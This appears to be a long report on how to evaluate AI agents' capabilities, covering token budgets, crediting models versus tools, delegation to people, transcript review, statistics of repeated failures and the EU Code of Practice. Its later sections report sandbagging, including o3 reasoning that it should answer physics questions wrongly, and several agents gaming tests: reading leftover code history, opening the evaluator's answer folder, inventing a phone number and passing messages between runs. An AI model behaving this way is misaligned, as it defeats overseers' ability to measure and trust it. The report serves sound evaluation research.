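These comparisons assume that someone can recognise the best attempt. An agent that writes software can often run tests, but people using a model for medical advice don't have the benchmark's scoring guide. Splitting the budget raised scores most on HealthBench, but that is also where a real user would find it hardest to choose among ten answers. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer in a run instead of the best, HealthBench scores fell the most, because models often replaced a good answer with a worse one.

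Telling the agent whether it is right has a similar effect. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25.2 points when the agent was told after each one whether it was correct, and 9.3 points without that feedback. The higher figure is a fair estimate for a task like breaking into a computer, where the agent can easily tell whether it has succeeded. For an open question about history or biology, the higher figure applies when the user already has the answer.

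### Choosing a budget

Irregular proposes choosing a budget by its cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. Suppose ten attempts with a low token limit cost $20 in total and one succeeds, so the cost per success is $20. With a higher limit, the ten attempts cost $40 and five succeed, so the cost per success is $8. With an even higher limit, they cost $90 and six succeed, so it is $15. The cost per success falls as the agent gets enough tokens to finish, then rises as failed attempts run longer.

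AISI suggests that evaluators look for the budget with the lowest average cost per success. That suits a company that wants to know what it would pay an agent to do routine work. That budget could be too low for testing dangerous capabilities, because the sixth success appears only at the highest limit, and on a particularly hard task such a success may be the only one. Someone who badly wants that result may not care that the average success costs $15 instead of $8. AISI now tests leading models at several budgets, with very large ones for the hardest tasks, and reports how the results change between them.

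## Separating the model's contribution from its helpers'

When an agent gets an interest rate from an online solver, the tester can record a success, but it isn't obvious which component to credit. The model found the solver and wrote the equation, the solver did the mathematics, and the scaffold passed messages between them.

One answer is to credit the whole system, because harm depends on what gets done. The victim of a cyberattack is no better off if a software layer like Incalmo, rather than the model, carried out most of the attack.

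One reason to measure the model's contribution separately is that other people may already have the tool, as with the web calculator. If a model only looks things up in a public database, restricting the model would leave the database available to everyone. Another reason is that a developer usually controls only the model. Users will connect it to other tools next year, so a score for one combination of model and tools is a poor guide to how the next one will perform. These arguments call for different measurements, and a tester can make both.

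### When a model counts as able

In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin count only the trained network as the model. They treat prompts, scaffolds and outside software that runs the model's code as background conditions, like the lighting in a room where an expert inspects a vase. On their account, a model can do something if there are background conditions in which it reliably succeeds whenever it "tries".

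Here, a model tries to add if addition best explains its output, whether or not the model has intentions. A tester can check this by changing the question. The answer should change when 23 + 34 becomes 24 + 34, but not when the word "plus" replaces the symbol. A model prompted to answer 57 to every question gets 23 + 34 right but fails this check.

The check excludes lucky successes and prompts that contain the answer, but it doesn't exclude successes that depend on a calculator. If a model sends the right numbers to a calculator, its answer changes when the sum changes and stays the same when the sum is only reworded. The model therefore counts as able to add, as it did under Apollo's definition of absolute capability.

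Harding and Sharadin propose that anything evaluators hold fixed in every test can count as part of the model, and that a sufficiently complex scaffold makes a new model. They regard the choice of what to count as largely a convention and don't say how complex the scaffold must be, so the evaluator still has to decide where to draw the system boundary.

Helpers can also reduce what a system can do. If a filter blocks every harmful answer a model writes, the model on this account keeps its general ability to give such answers and lacks it only in that deployment. A regulator who tested only the filtered product would not know what the model could do if someone obtained it without the filter.

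### Four tests of one task

To measure each part's contribution, an evaluator can run the same tasks with and without it. Suppose the tasks are loan questions in everyday language and the tool is an equation solver. These success rates are invented:

| | No solver | Solver |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 5% | 30% |
| Model | 20% | 75% |

A script with neither the model nor the solver gives the most common interest rate as its answer every time and is right on 5% of the questions. A script that uses the solver without the model puts the first three numbers in each question into a standard equation and answers 30% correctly.

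Evaluators can easily forget to include the fixed script, but without that comparison they can't tell how much the model adds to the solver. In *LEGION* (2026), a benchmark in which agents investigate simulated cyberattacks, the agents did significantly better than fixed playbooks, so following rules wasn't enough to match them. The script has to be a serious attempt, since a bad one makes the model look more useful than it is.

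Alone, the model adds 15 points to the 5% baseline and the solver adds 25. If these gains simply added up, the pair would score 45%. It scores 75%, so the interaction is 30 points:

75 − 20 − 30 + 5 = 30

The extra 30 points come from questions where the script can't write the equation and the model can't solve it, so removing either the model or the solver loses all 30.

Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide the whole 70-point gain between the parts. Each part's share is the average of what it adds across every possible order of adding the parts. The model adds 15 points if it comes first (from 5% to 20%) and 45 if it comes second (from 30% to 75%), for an average of 30. The solver adds 25 or 55, for an average of 40. With only two parts, this is the same as splitting the interaction equally between them.

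A developer and a regulator would use these figures differently:

| Figure | Use to a developer | Use to a regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Both together, 75% | Describing the product to customers | Judging a release that includes the solver |
| Model alone, 20% | Predicting performance when the solver is down | Judging a release if users can't get the solver |
| Model's gain once the solver is there, 45 points | Showing solver owners why they should buy the model | Judging what a release adds if the solver is already public |
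| Solver's gain once the model is there, 55 points | Deciding whether to build the solver in | Deciding whether to restrict the solver |
| Interaction, 30 points | Deciding whether to improve how the two work together | Finding dangers that separate tests miss |
| Shapley values, 30 and 40 points | Dividing credit or revenue between two teams | Very little |

The Shapley values are of little use to a regulator because they don't predict the effect of any decision. Withholding the model from people who have the solver would lower their success rate by 45 points, not 30.

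The size of the interaction also depends on whether it is measured in percentage points or odds. The model alone multiplies the baseline odds of success by 4.75, and the solver alone multiplies them by 8.14. Multiplying the baseline odds by both factors predicts a success rate of 67%, which leaves only eight percentage points for the interaction. Evaluators should therefore report all four success rates along with any summary of them.

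### Tools that contain someone else's work

A real agent has more than two parts, and the number of combinations doubles with each added part. Ten tools can be combined in 1,024 ways, and 20 in more than a million. *AgentSHAP* (2025) therefore estimates the Shapley values of an agent's tools from a random sample of combinations. *Who's the MVP?* (2025) calculates Shapley values for modules such as planning and reflection by swapping each for an alternative in every possible combination.

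*More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) tested all 32 combinations of five scaffold parts with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model. On questions that require linking several facts, scored from 0 to 1, tool use had a Shapley value of 0.177 and planning had one of −0.029, so adding a planning instruction made the agent slightly worse on average. Reflection, in which the model reviews its own work, had a value near zero on these questions but 0.065 on school maths problems. Adding reflection to tool use lowered the small model's score but raised a 70-billion-parameter model's score by about the same amount. A tool's Shapley value therefore can't be carried over to another task or model.

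Some of the credit given to a tool may belong to whoever built it. *The Tool Illusion* (2026) found that tools written by language models for web agents mainly transfer ability in one direction, presumably from a stronger model that writes them to a weaker one that uses them. A tool can also do the hard part of the task. *LEGION* includes a test that leaves out tools such as one that lists a company's risky users, because they do some of the detection themselves. But if the agent writes its own solver during the test, the solver's contribution counts as the model's.

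### Problems that only the combination solves

Overall success rates can hide whether a model and its tool solve the same problems. In *Thor*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2022) combined a language model with Sledgehammer, a program that searches a mathematical library for useful facts and tries to complete a proof with them. On 3,000 theorems, the language model alone proved 39.0% and Sledgehammer alone proved 25.7%, while 48.8% were proved by at least one of the two. The combined system proved 57.0%, so at least 8.2% of the theorems were proved only by the combined system.

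The interaction is nevertheless negative, at 57.0 − 39.0 − 25.7 = −7.7 points, assuming a system with neither part proves nothing. This is because 15.9% of the theorems could be proved by either part alone, and subtracting both scores subtracts that overlap twice. A tester who looked only at the interaction would conclude that the two parts merely duplicate each other and would miss the theorems that needed both. The language model alone might have proved some of these with more attempts.

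### With tools or because of tools

Guo, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *With Tools or Because of Tools?*, compared solved problems in this way for two agents that answer questions about images. The agents, DeepEyesV2 and Thyme, can write and run code to crop or enlarge a picture, or to do a calculation. Each attempted 15 benchmarks covering photographs, text in images, charts and visual maths problems, under these conditions:

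- The agent has its usual tools.
- The same agent has a prompt that forbids code and asks for reasoning in text.
- A separate model, trained on similar data without any tool calls, answers in text.
- The agent's tool calls stay in its record, but the results are blank.
- The results stay in the record, but the tool calls are missing.

The last two conditions separate the effect of writing a tool call from the effect of reading its result. DeepEyesV2's behavior was closer to usual when it had the calls without the results than when it had the results without the calls. Some of its apparent benefit from tools may therefore come from writing code as it reasons.

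Few problems needed the tools. Of the problems DeepEyesV2 solved with tools available, 93.2% were also solved by at least one of the two text-only systems. For Thyme the figure was 96.0%. In 9.3% of the cases where DeepEyesV2 called a tool, it was right and its tool-free version was wrong. In 9.4%, the reverse was true.

These figures probably understate what the tools did, because Thyme called a tool on only 804 problems, fewer than 3% of the total. It answered 16,934 problems correctly, so at least 95% of its successes involved no tool call, which helps explain why text-only systems could match them.

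The 93.2% also counts a success in either of two text-only attempts, one of them by a different model. In a four-way comparison, the "model alone" figure should come from the same model that was tested with tools. On that basis, DeepEyesV2 without tools missed about 15% of the problems it solved with them across the benchmarks, rather than 6.8%. On MathVision, a set of hard visual maths problems, it missed 43%. Some of these differences will be due to chance, since an agent doesn't always solve the same problems twice.

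Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) show in *Are Tools All We Need?* how much a tool's measured contribution depends on the control. They gave GPT-4.1 mini school maths problems padded with distracting text. It solved 90.7% by reasoning alone, 76.6% with a calculator, and 48.8% with a dummy tool that returned nothing useful. Its score with the calculator was 28 points higher than with the dummy tool but 14 points lower than with no tool. A dummy tool can also mislead a model that trusts it, so the 28-point gain probably overstates the calculator's contribution.

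Code can help much more on harder problems. Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, gave a small model 256 attempts at each of 512 difficult maths problems. It solved 15.4% of the problems with Python but not without it, and 1.8% without Python but not with it. The version with Python had also received extra training, which may explain part of the gain. But their general argument is sound. A few lines of code can check ten million numbers, while a model that wrote out each check in words would exceed its token limit.

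### Tasks that require acting on the world

The image results may not carry over to agents that act. A question about a photograph usually comes with everything needed to answer it, and cropping or enlarging only makes the information easier to see. But an agent can't book a flight by reasoning alone. Without a tool it would fail every time, and all of its successes would count as "tool-only". That figure wouldn't measure how much the model contributed, so the comparison with a tool that runs without the model matters more.

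*SO-101 Bench* (Hickok, 2026) made such a comparison with a cheap robot arm. The tasks included placing a flower pot next to a bottle opener. The helper was Galaxea 0.5, a robot-control model trained on demonstrations. The table gives success rates on the same 60 simulated tasks.

| What controlled the arm | Success |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol, calling tools directly | 35% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, writing code | 67% |
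| Galaxea 0.5 alone | 53% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, writing code and leaving the grasping to Galaxea 0.5 | 85% |

With neither model controlling it, the arm would presumably score zero. The interaction is then −35 points, because each model could do many of the tasks without the other. The pair's 85% is close to the 84% that two independent attempts would achieve if either success counted. But averaging over easy and hard tasks can again hide a real benefit from combining the models. When the arm had to rotate an object to fit a tight space, the pair succeeded 75% of the time, while none of the nine learned control models in the benchmark exceeded 17% alone.

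Sol's two scores also differ by 32 points even though only the scaffold changed, so "the model alone" is not a fixed quantity. On a real robot arm, the language-model agent succeeded in 29 of 45 attempts and Galaxea in 24, but there were too few attempts to be sure of a difference. The simulator also paused while Sol was thinking, whereas the real world would have kept moving.

### A person with the same tools

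A fixed script is a weak substitute for a person. Suppose a bookkeeper using the equation solver answers 70% of the loan questions correctly and a novice using it answers 35%. The agent's score of 75% is then 45 points higher than the script's, 40 higher than the novice's and five higher than the bookkeeper's. The agent may still matter a great deal to the bookkeeper's employer if it answers a thousand questions in the time a person needs for one.

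If the worry is that people will use a model as an assistant, the evaluator should compare people who have the tools and the model with similar people who have only the tools. Harding and Sharadin distinguish what users can do with a model from what the model can do. Inexperienced programmers might be able to create malware with help from a model that couldn't create it alone.

CSIS adds a "gate" to its picture of a ladder with missing rungs. The gate is the point at which a particular harmful outcome becomes feasible for a particular actor. Its height represents the difficulty of achieving the outcome, not its severity. An evaluator has to specify the outcome and the actor, list what the actor already has, and identify which obstacle the model removes. The evaluator then measures any change in speed, scale, reliability, concealment or required expertise, and records what human help is still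 needed and which physical obstacles remain. CSIS also recommends checking whether the same capability helps defenders.

Comparing success rates can miss a real contribution. If an actor lacks both knowledge and equipment and a model supplies all the knowledge, the success rate stays at zero. But the model has brought the actor closer to success, and an actor who later obtains the equipment will succeed because of that help.

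Two human trials that CSIS describes fit this pattern. In one, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. If 10% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, about 34% of the model group would have. In the other, 153 participants had to do laboratory work, and AI had no significant effect on whether they completed its stages. That trial used models from mid-2025, so current ones may help more, and a trial of that size could have missed a modest effect.

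## Designing an evaluation that covers indirect routes

To work out what a helper contributed, an evaluator needs results from several conditions and has to plan these before the first run. Suppose, as a harmless example, that an evaluator wants to know whether an agent can find the names on a village's war memorial. A model is unlikely to give the right names for most villages without help, but photographs of some memorials are online, and someone could go and look at the others. The results for this example are invented.

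### The outcome, not the method

The evaluator chooses 60 villages and defines success for each as a complete list of the names on its memorial, in the order they appear. The instructions don't mention websites, emails or parish clerks. Before the test, the evaluator photographs all 60 memorials, which provides the right answers and shows that the task is possible.

Anthropic likewise advises testers to grade what an agent produces instead of the steps it takes, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the designers didn't expect. Testers still need to define the outcome carefully. Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking test because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better result.

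In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) defined success by a real-world outcome. They asked an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 to write a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. They cared less about the programming than about whether the agent could handle the certificates, the privacy policy and Apple's forms. The app appeared in the store after ten days and cost about $1,000. The agent built and submitted it in 45 minutes for $25, and nearly all the remaining cost came from checking whether Apple had finished its review.

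### What is inside the system and what it can reach

Next, the evaluator sets the system boundary. In the memorial test, the system includes the model, the scaffold, the agent's stored notes and any subagents the agent starts, and everything else is a helper. Because the subagents are part of the system, their tokens count towards the agent's budget.

People involved in a test can either help the agent with its task or keep the test running. A parish clerk who answers the agent's email is a route to the answer, but an evaluator who restarts a crashed server is not. In the App Store test, people stepped in five times. Four of these interventions were either steps that Apple's rules reserve for a person or repairs to the setup, and the other was needed because the agent had lost track of login details it already had. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that blaming a crash on the setup rather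 than the agent was a judgement call, and they recommend recording every intervention so that readers can judge for themselves.

The evaluator then lists what the agent could reach in the intended deployment. It helps to start from the agent's permissions, because a list that starts from the task tends to include only the obvious routes. The memorial agent's network connection, accounts and money give it access to:

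- a browser, a command line and a program that sharpens photographs
- a national register of memorials and a catalogue of 1,000 other tools
- another company's agent that specialises in reading worn lettering
- parish clerks and local volunteers, whom it can email and pay

The list of indirect routes should also include files that other agents can read or write. The list will still be incomplete, so the evaluator should let the agent search freely in some runs and add any new routes the agent finds.

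### Four conditions

The agent attempts all 60 villages under each of four conditions:

| Condition | What the agent can use | Successes out of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct action | Only the question | 0 |
| Supplied tools | The national register and the photo program | 18 |
| Tools it has to find | The open web, the command line and the tool catalogue as well | 24 |
| Delegation | Email, £20 and the lettering agent as well | 45 |

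A direct-invocation test would have recorded complete failure on a task the same agent can do 75% of the time. The agent also did better when it had to find its own tools, because it found photographs in county archives, whereas the evaluator had supplied one register.

The evaluator should grade all four conditions the same way, but the prompts can differ. NAAIMES notes that a prompt that doesn't suit a model reveals little about what the model can do, and an agent with an email account may need to be told that it is allowed to write to people.

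Each condition includes everything from the one before, but scores may not rise, because extra tools can distract an agent. The evaluator should therefore run all four conditions, even if the agent fails with everything available. If the agent succeeds in any of them, it can achieve the outcome.

### Raising the budget, including the waiting time

AISI's experiments showed that a low token limit can hide a capability. A small budget or a short time limit can do the same, because delegation takes money and time. Suppose the agent in the delegation condition has 29 right answers after three days, 41 after a week, 45 after two weeks and still 45 after four. If the evaluator had stopped after an hour, hardly anyone would have replied to the agent, and its score would have been close to the 24 it got without delegation.

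The evaluator also tries doubling the tokens and raising the £20 to £40. If neither change raises the score, it has levelled off for this scaffold and these helpers.

### Reading transcripts to find the route

A score doesn't show how the agent got its answers. Suppose the agent in the delegation condition got 47 villages right, but the transcripts show that it opened the evaluator's folder of photographs in two of those runs. The evaluator locks the folder and repeats the two runs. Both fail, which leaves 45 correct answers. Of these, 23 relied on online sources, 16 on a reply from a person and six on the lettering agent.

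Nobody can read every transcript in a large test. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) recommends sampling both passes and failures, and looking closely at runs that reached a limit, had tool errors or succeeded in suspiciously few steps. In its example, a model did unexpectedly badly on cybersecurity tasks. Reading some of the transcripts showed that the model had declined to do key steps or had stopped halfway. A search for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry" found only some of these refusals. An evaluator who doesn't read any transcripts could mistake a refusal for a lack of ability.

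The transcripts need to cover subagents as well. *Transect* (2026) describes software that records what each subagent did at every turn. In the App Store test, the agent started handing status checks to subagents without prompting and shortened its notes. Together, these changes cut its running cost from $35 an hour to $3. It also invented a phone number for one of Apple's forms instead of asking for one. A pass-or-fail score would not have shown the changes in how the agent worked or the invented number.

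### What to report with the score

*Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a claim about a model's capabilities is only a claim about a testing configuration if it omits how the testers elicited them. The memorial evaluator should therefore publish all four scores with the model and scaffold versions, dates, helpers, budgets, number of attempts and any interventions.

The computing resources available during a test can affect the score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports a six-point difference on Terminal-Bench 2.0 between the setups with the most and the least resources.

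*Claw-Eval* (2026) avoids commercial scaffolds because they change between releases, so nobody can reproduce the scores. This makes sense for comparing models, but if users will run the agent in a commercial scaffold, an evaluation of that deployment has to include that scaffold.

### Too many combinations

The memorial agent has five kinds of help that the evaluator could switch on or off: the photo program, the tool catalogue, the lettering agent, email and money. Testing all 32 combinations on each of 60 villages would take 1,920 runs and, at $10 a run, cost $19,200.

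A cheaper approach is to start with everything available and remove one kind of help at a time, which takes six conditions, 360 runs and $3,600. However, this approach can miss helpers that substitute for each other. If a volunteer and the lettering agent can both read a worn stone, removing either one changes little, and the evaluator might wrongly conclude that neither matters. The transcripts should show which helpers do the same job, and the evaluator can then remove those together.

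### Services that change during the test

If volunteers add photographs to the national register every week, an agent tested in June has an advantage over one tested in March. The evaluator can run trials from all four conditions in random order over the same few weeks, and repeat some searches at the start and end to see what has changed.

Running the test can also change later results. A volunteer who photographs a memorial for one run may put the picture online, where the AI system can find it during a later run.

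A saved copy of the web would prevent both problems but would also remove every route that isn't in the copy. Saved copies are therefore better for comparing models, and live services for finding out what an agent can reach. As Kapoor and colleagues point out, online information keeps growing, so results from live tests a year apart aren't comparable.

### Simulated helpers

The evaluator could recruit willing clerks for one round of the memorial test. Repeating the test for every budget and combination would ask too much of them, so the evaluator might have a language model play the clerk.

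Simulated people are often too helpful. *UserProxyBench* (2026) gives the example of a simulated customer who provides a phone number before the agent asks for it, which removes part of the task. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on the same 165 tasks. The simulators gave more information at the start and pushed back less when things went wrong than the people did.

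In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that simulated users made agents look better than they were on moderately difficult tasks but worse on hard ones. Using a different model to simulate the user changed success rates by up to nine percentage points.

Faulty instructions to a simulator can also make a task impossible. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, found flaws in 25 of the 50 tasks in τ-Bench Airline, a test of customer service agents. Eight of the 25 had ambiguous instructions for the simulated customer. When the researchers left out all 25, the average share of tasks that an agent solved five times in a row rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. The share rose mainly because there were half as many tasks, since the average agent met that standard on about 10.4 of the original 50 and 10 of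 the remaining 25. The increase therefore doesn't show that agents could do the flawed tasks if someone fixed them.

An evaluator can test the agent with two simulated clerks, one who answers every email promptly and one who ignores most and answers the rest vaguely. If the agent succeeds with both, the choice of simulator probably doesn't matter much. If it succeeds only with the helpful one, the evaluator needs a small trial with real people.

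### Runs that affect one another

In some internal tests, Anthropic found that Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the history of code changes left over from earlier trials. People can also carry information between runs. For example, a clerk who looked up the names during one run can provide them immediately in the next.

Each run should start on a clean machine with its own accounts, and no clerk should get the same question twice. Before the test starts, the evaluator should also try to pass a message from one run to another, since OpenAI's agents found a way to do so before the attack on Hugging Face. If agents communicate during a test, their results are no longer independent, and the evaluator is in effect testing the whole group.

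### What 60 failures prove

In the direct-action condition, the agent failed on all 60 villages. If its true success rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of 60 failures in a row is (1 − p)⁶⁰. This equals 5% when:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049

The evaluator can therefore say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 5%. The rule of three, a shortcut that divides three by the number of runs, gives almost the same answer.

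A success rate below 5% can still be high enough to matter. If the true rate is 1%, there is a 55% chance that 60 attempts will all fail, but someone who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success. For a task that only has to succeed once, the evaluator may need a much lower limit on the success rate. Kaur (2026) calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that it takes 299 consecutive failures to bring the limit down to 1%, and 2,995 to bring it to 0.1%. Of eight widely used sets of safety tests, seven were large enough for the 1% limit and none for the 0.1% limit.

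These calculations assume the runs are independent. Suppose a different agent has web access and also fails on all 60 villages, which are in 12 counties with five villages each. If a county's archive is offline, the agent may fail on all five of its villages for that reason. The formula for teams of agents with shared mistakes applies here too. With a correlation of 0.5 between runs in the same county, each county's five runs count as only about 1.7 independent runs, so the 60 runs count as about 20, and the upper limit rises from 5% to roughly 14%. Kaur treats this correction as an approximation and recommends a statistical model of the groups for the published figure. Similarly, an agent that writes to eight people in one run has had one trial, not eight, because its later messages depend on the earlier replies.

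The evaluator also has to know that a capable system would have passed. Let q₁ be the chance that a system with the capability succeeds in one run, and q₀ the chance that a system without it does. Each failure multiplies the odds that the system is capable by:

(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)

If q₁ is 90% and q₀ is 10%, one failure cuts the odds that the system is capable to a ninth of their previous value. But if the task depends on email and the test's mail server silently discards every message, capable systems fail as often as incapable ones. The ratio is then 1, and even a thousand failures don't change the odds.

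Kaur recommends measuring q₁ with a positive control, which is a system known to have the capability. For the memorials, this could be a person with the same tools and email account. Anthropic says that when a leading model fails every one of many trials, the task is usually broken. Opus 4.5's score on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research, rose from 42% to 95% after Anthropic fixed several faults in the test and used a less restrictive scaffold.

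The result applies only to the configuration tested, however careful the statistics. The agent succeeded less than 5% of the time without tools and 75% of the time when it could write to people.

### Whether a test can ever set an upper limit

Like Sharkey and colleagues, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that tests of behaviour can set only lower bounds on capability. Their reason is that nobody has a principled way to tell whether a test has drawn out a system's best performance. For example, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of one type of software flaw on a cybersecurity benchmark, but with a new scaffold it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% with several attempts.

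Barnett and Thiergart allow a possible exception for misuse, where evaluators need to find only everything an attacker could get a model to do, rather than everything it can do. This assumes that the evaluators are better than attackers at drawing out dangerous capabilities, that they consider every route an attacker might take, and that attackers can't steal the model and work on it themselves. Barnett and Thiergart thought that the evaluations of 2024 did not meet these conditions.

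They see no such exception for an AI system that acts on its own harmful aims. It might be better at using its abilities than the evaluators are at drawing them out. It might also do badly in the test on purpose, which is called sandbagging.

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* partly answers Barnett and Thiergart, though it doesn't mention them. It looks for an upper limit on the harm a model could do in one deployment, rather than on everything the model could ever do. The evaluator replaces each untrusted person or model with a stand-in that is at least as dangerous. If the stand-in can't cause the harm, the evaluator infers that the original can't either.

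A team of testers can stand in for human attackers. Redwood Research suggests that 100 full-time contractors would probably outnumber and outperform the terrorists who might act alone. The contractors couldn't match the whole open-source community, but they could use every method it publishes. The argument assumes that the deployment stays fixed during the test. If it changes later, the developer has to repeat the test and keep the software secure enough to respond to a bad result.

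For the model itself, the developer has to show either that sandbagging is unlikely or that extra training would remove it. The second argument has three requirements:

- A model that would sandbag in the test would also do so in training.
- The training penalises poor performance, so people must be able to recognise or demonstrate good performance.
- The penalty actually changes the model's behaviour.

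Developers can check their methods on a model they have deliberately trained to underperform, but a model that learned to sandbag on its own might behave differently.

Some of the reasons Redwood Research gave in a post for thinking sandbagging unlikely have weakened. Redwood judged that the models of the time couldn't sandbag selectively, but Kirgis and colleagues cite a case in which OpenAI's o3 reasoned that it should answer physics questions wrongly to avoid a penalty. Redwood also suggested that sandbagging would produce a suspicious pattern of strengths and weaknesses, but *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) cites research showing that training can make a model imitate the consistent, roughly realistic profile of a weaker one.

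The two positions are close on misuse, since both rely on testers who can outdo the attackers. They differ more about the model itself. Barnett and Thiergart think behavioural tests cannot solve the problem, while Redwood Research considers it a messy question that experiments can partly answer.

Evaluators can't easily assume a fixed deployment for an agent with open web access, because the tools it can find, and so the indirect routes open to it, change every day. The assumption is more realistic for an agent on a closed network with a short list of tools and a known group of users. An evaluator might then conclude that the system is unlikely to achieve the outcome in that deployment, but not that the model can't achieve it anywhere.

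### When to test again

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that the risks can change when a system gets more powerful tools, different users or a new institutional setting. Whatever the law requires, an evaluator can decide in advance which changes will trigger a new test and which parts to repeat:

| Change after release | Why the old result may no longer hold | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
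| New tool catalogue or better search | The agent may find a tool that it missed or that didn't exist | The condition in which it has to find tools |
| New partner model | The partner may have a missing skill, or accept a request that others refuse | Delegation |
| Cheaper compute | The same money pays for more tokens and more attempts | The hardest tasks, with larger budgets |
| New scaffold | The agent may plan better or recover from more errors | A sample of tasks from every condition |
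| New permission, such as payments or shared files | A closed route is now open | Every condition that includes the permission |
| New group of users | They may bring expertise, data or accounts of their own | Delegation, with people like them |

Evaluators can prepare for cheaper compute by testing with more tokens than users can afford today. If users can afford 10 million tokens and the evaluator tests with 40 million, the result will cover what users can afford until prices fall by more than three quarters. Other changes are harder to anticipate, and some, such as the release of a new partner model, happen without the developer doing anything. The developer could therefore rerun a few tasks that the agent nearly completed, about once a month, and repeat the full test if the agent starts to succeed at them.

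### The objection from cost and false alarms

A developer could object that testing every reachable route would cost too much and would make any system look dangerous. The second objection arises because even a simple program could email every parish clerk in the country, and almost anyone can get almost anything done with enough money and enough people to ask for help.

Nobody can afford to test every route, but an evaluator can get most of the information from a few conditions and use the transcripts to decide which others are worth running. The main run of the App Store test cost about $1,000, and setting it up took another $50 and eight hours of staff time. A developer can also close a route instead of testing everything an agent might do with it. For example, if the developer can't afford to test what the memorial agent would achieve by hiring people, it can release the agent without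 the ability to make payments. It then only has to test whether the agent can get around that restriction.

To deal with false alarms, the evaluator can run the helpers without the model, as with the equation solver. Suppose a program that sends the same letter to every clerk gets the right names for 33 of the 60 villages. The agent's 45 is then only 12 more than anyone with a mailing list could get. In a test of a dangerous task, the evaluator could make the same comparison and include speed, cost and skill. This would distinguish a system that makes the harm easier from one that only uses help everyone already has.

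These replies work less well for models that anyone can download. The developer can't close a route on someone else's computer, keep the deployment fixed or withdraw the model if a later test goes badly. The evaluator can report what the model achieved in testing and which routes remain untested, but has little basis for setting an upper limit on what the model can do.

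## What safety frameworks and laws ask of evaluators

The company that made the model largely decides which routes to test. It defines which capabilities matter in its own safety framework, and its staff decide which tools and how much compute the model gets. In the European Union, developers of the most advanced models also have legal duties.

### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers to assess and reduce "systemic risk", roughly the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes how they can do so. Its Safety and Security chapter lists four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control over a model; large cyberattacks; and mass manipulation. When the Code came out, CSET, a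 research centre at Georgetown University, called this chapter the clearest statement yet of how the EU expects developers to test their models.

Companies must comply with the Act, but signing the Code is voluntary. The European Commission presents the Code as one way to show compliance, though signing it is not conclusive proof. According to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, the timetable set in 2025 let the Commission's AI Office enforce the rules from 2026 for new models and from 2027 for existing ones.

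Scaffolding can affect which models the rules cover. The European Commission (2024) notes that a model less capable than the leading ones may still pose systemic risks because of its reach, scalability or scaffolding.

### Matching likely users and misusers

Signatories to the Code agree to use "at least state-of-the-art" elicitation. They might change the test-time compute, scaffold, tools or prompts, or fine-tune the model, which means giving it extra training. At a minimum, they have to match two things:

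- the elicitation skills of the people who might misuse the model in the scenario they are studying
- the way they expect people to use the model, including its scaffold and tools

Expected use includes products the developer is planning or only considering. It also includes products built on similar models, if the developer knows about them and can't rule out that its own model will be used in a similar way. A company that releases an agent in the autumn and plans to let it make payments in the spring would have trouble justifying autumn tests without payments.

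The table compares the Code with the recommendations that Sharkey and colleagues at Apollo made in 2023.

| Route or change | EU Code | Apollo's recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Supplied tools | Match the tools and scaffold of expected users | Test before giving the system new tools |
| Tools the system could find | No specific rule | Look for dangers that new affordances would put within reach |
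| Delegation to other agents | Consider it as a source of risk, with no specific test | Audit scaffolds that link several models |
| Change in access after release | Reassess if the change is material | Audit the proposed change first |

The duty to match expected use still covers some tools that a model could find for itself. If a product lets an agent search a catalogue of 10,000 tools, equivalent access means giving the test agent the same catalogue and search program. Signatories must also do some open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. If the agent has a web connection, this testing could reveal other ways it can find tools.

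The Code lists access to other AI systems, computing power and physical systems. The list does not include people a model could hire, although the Code separately treats the ability to persuade or deceive people as a source of risk. An evaluator could therefore follow the specific elicitation rules without testing whether an agent can get a person to do part of a task.

The Code calls for enough compute for long, parallel and repeated runs, but it doesn't set a token budget either. It describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. It defines the attackers who might steal a model more precisely, with one category covering groups comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on an operation.

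Evaluators could use those figures to decide how much effort to put into a test. AISI's cybersecurity runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 each on average, so $1 million would pay for roughly 100,000 of them. No evaluator is likely to run that many, but a test with five attempts can fall far short of what a well-funded attacker could try.

### Audits when a system's access changes

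Sharkey and colleagues want audits before any change to a system's affordances, including new plugins and scaffolds, wider distribution and weaker guardrails. The audits would include a risk assessment, scenario planning and evaluations. They also suggested that an advanced agent could have to get a person's permission before it goes online, spends money, starts new copies of itself or runs code. Those four actions give an agent most of its indirect ways to reach a goal.

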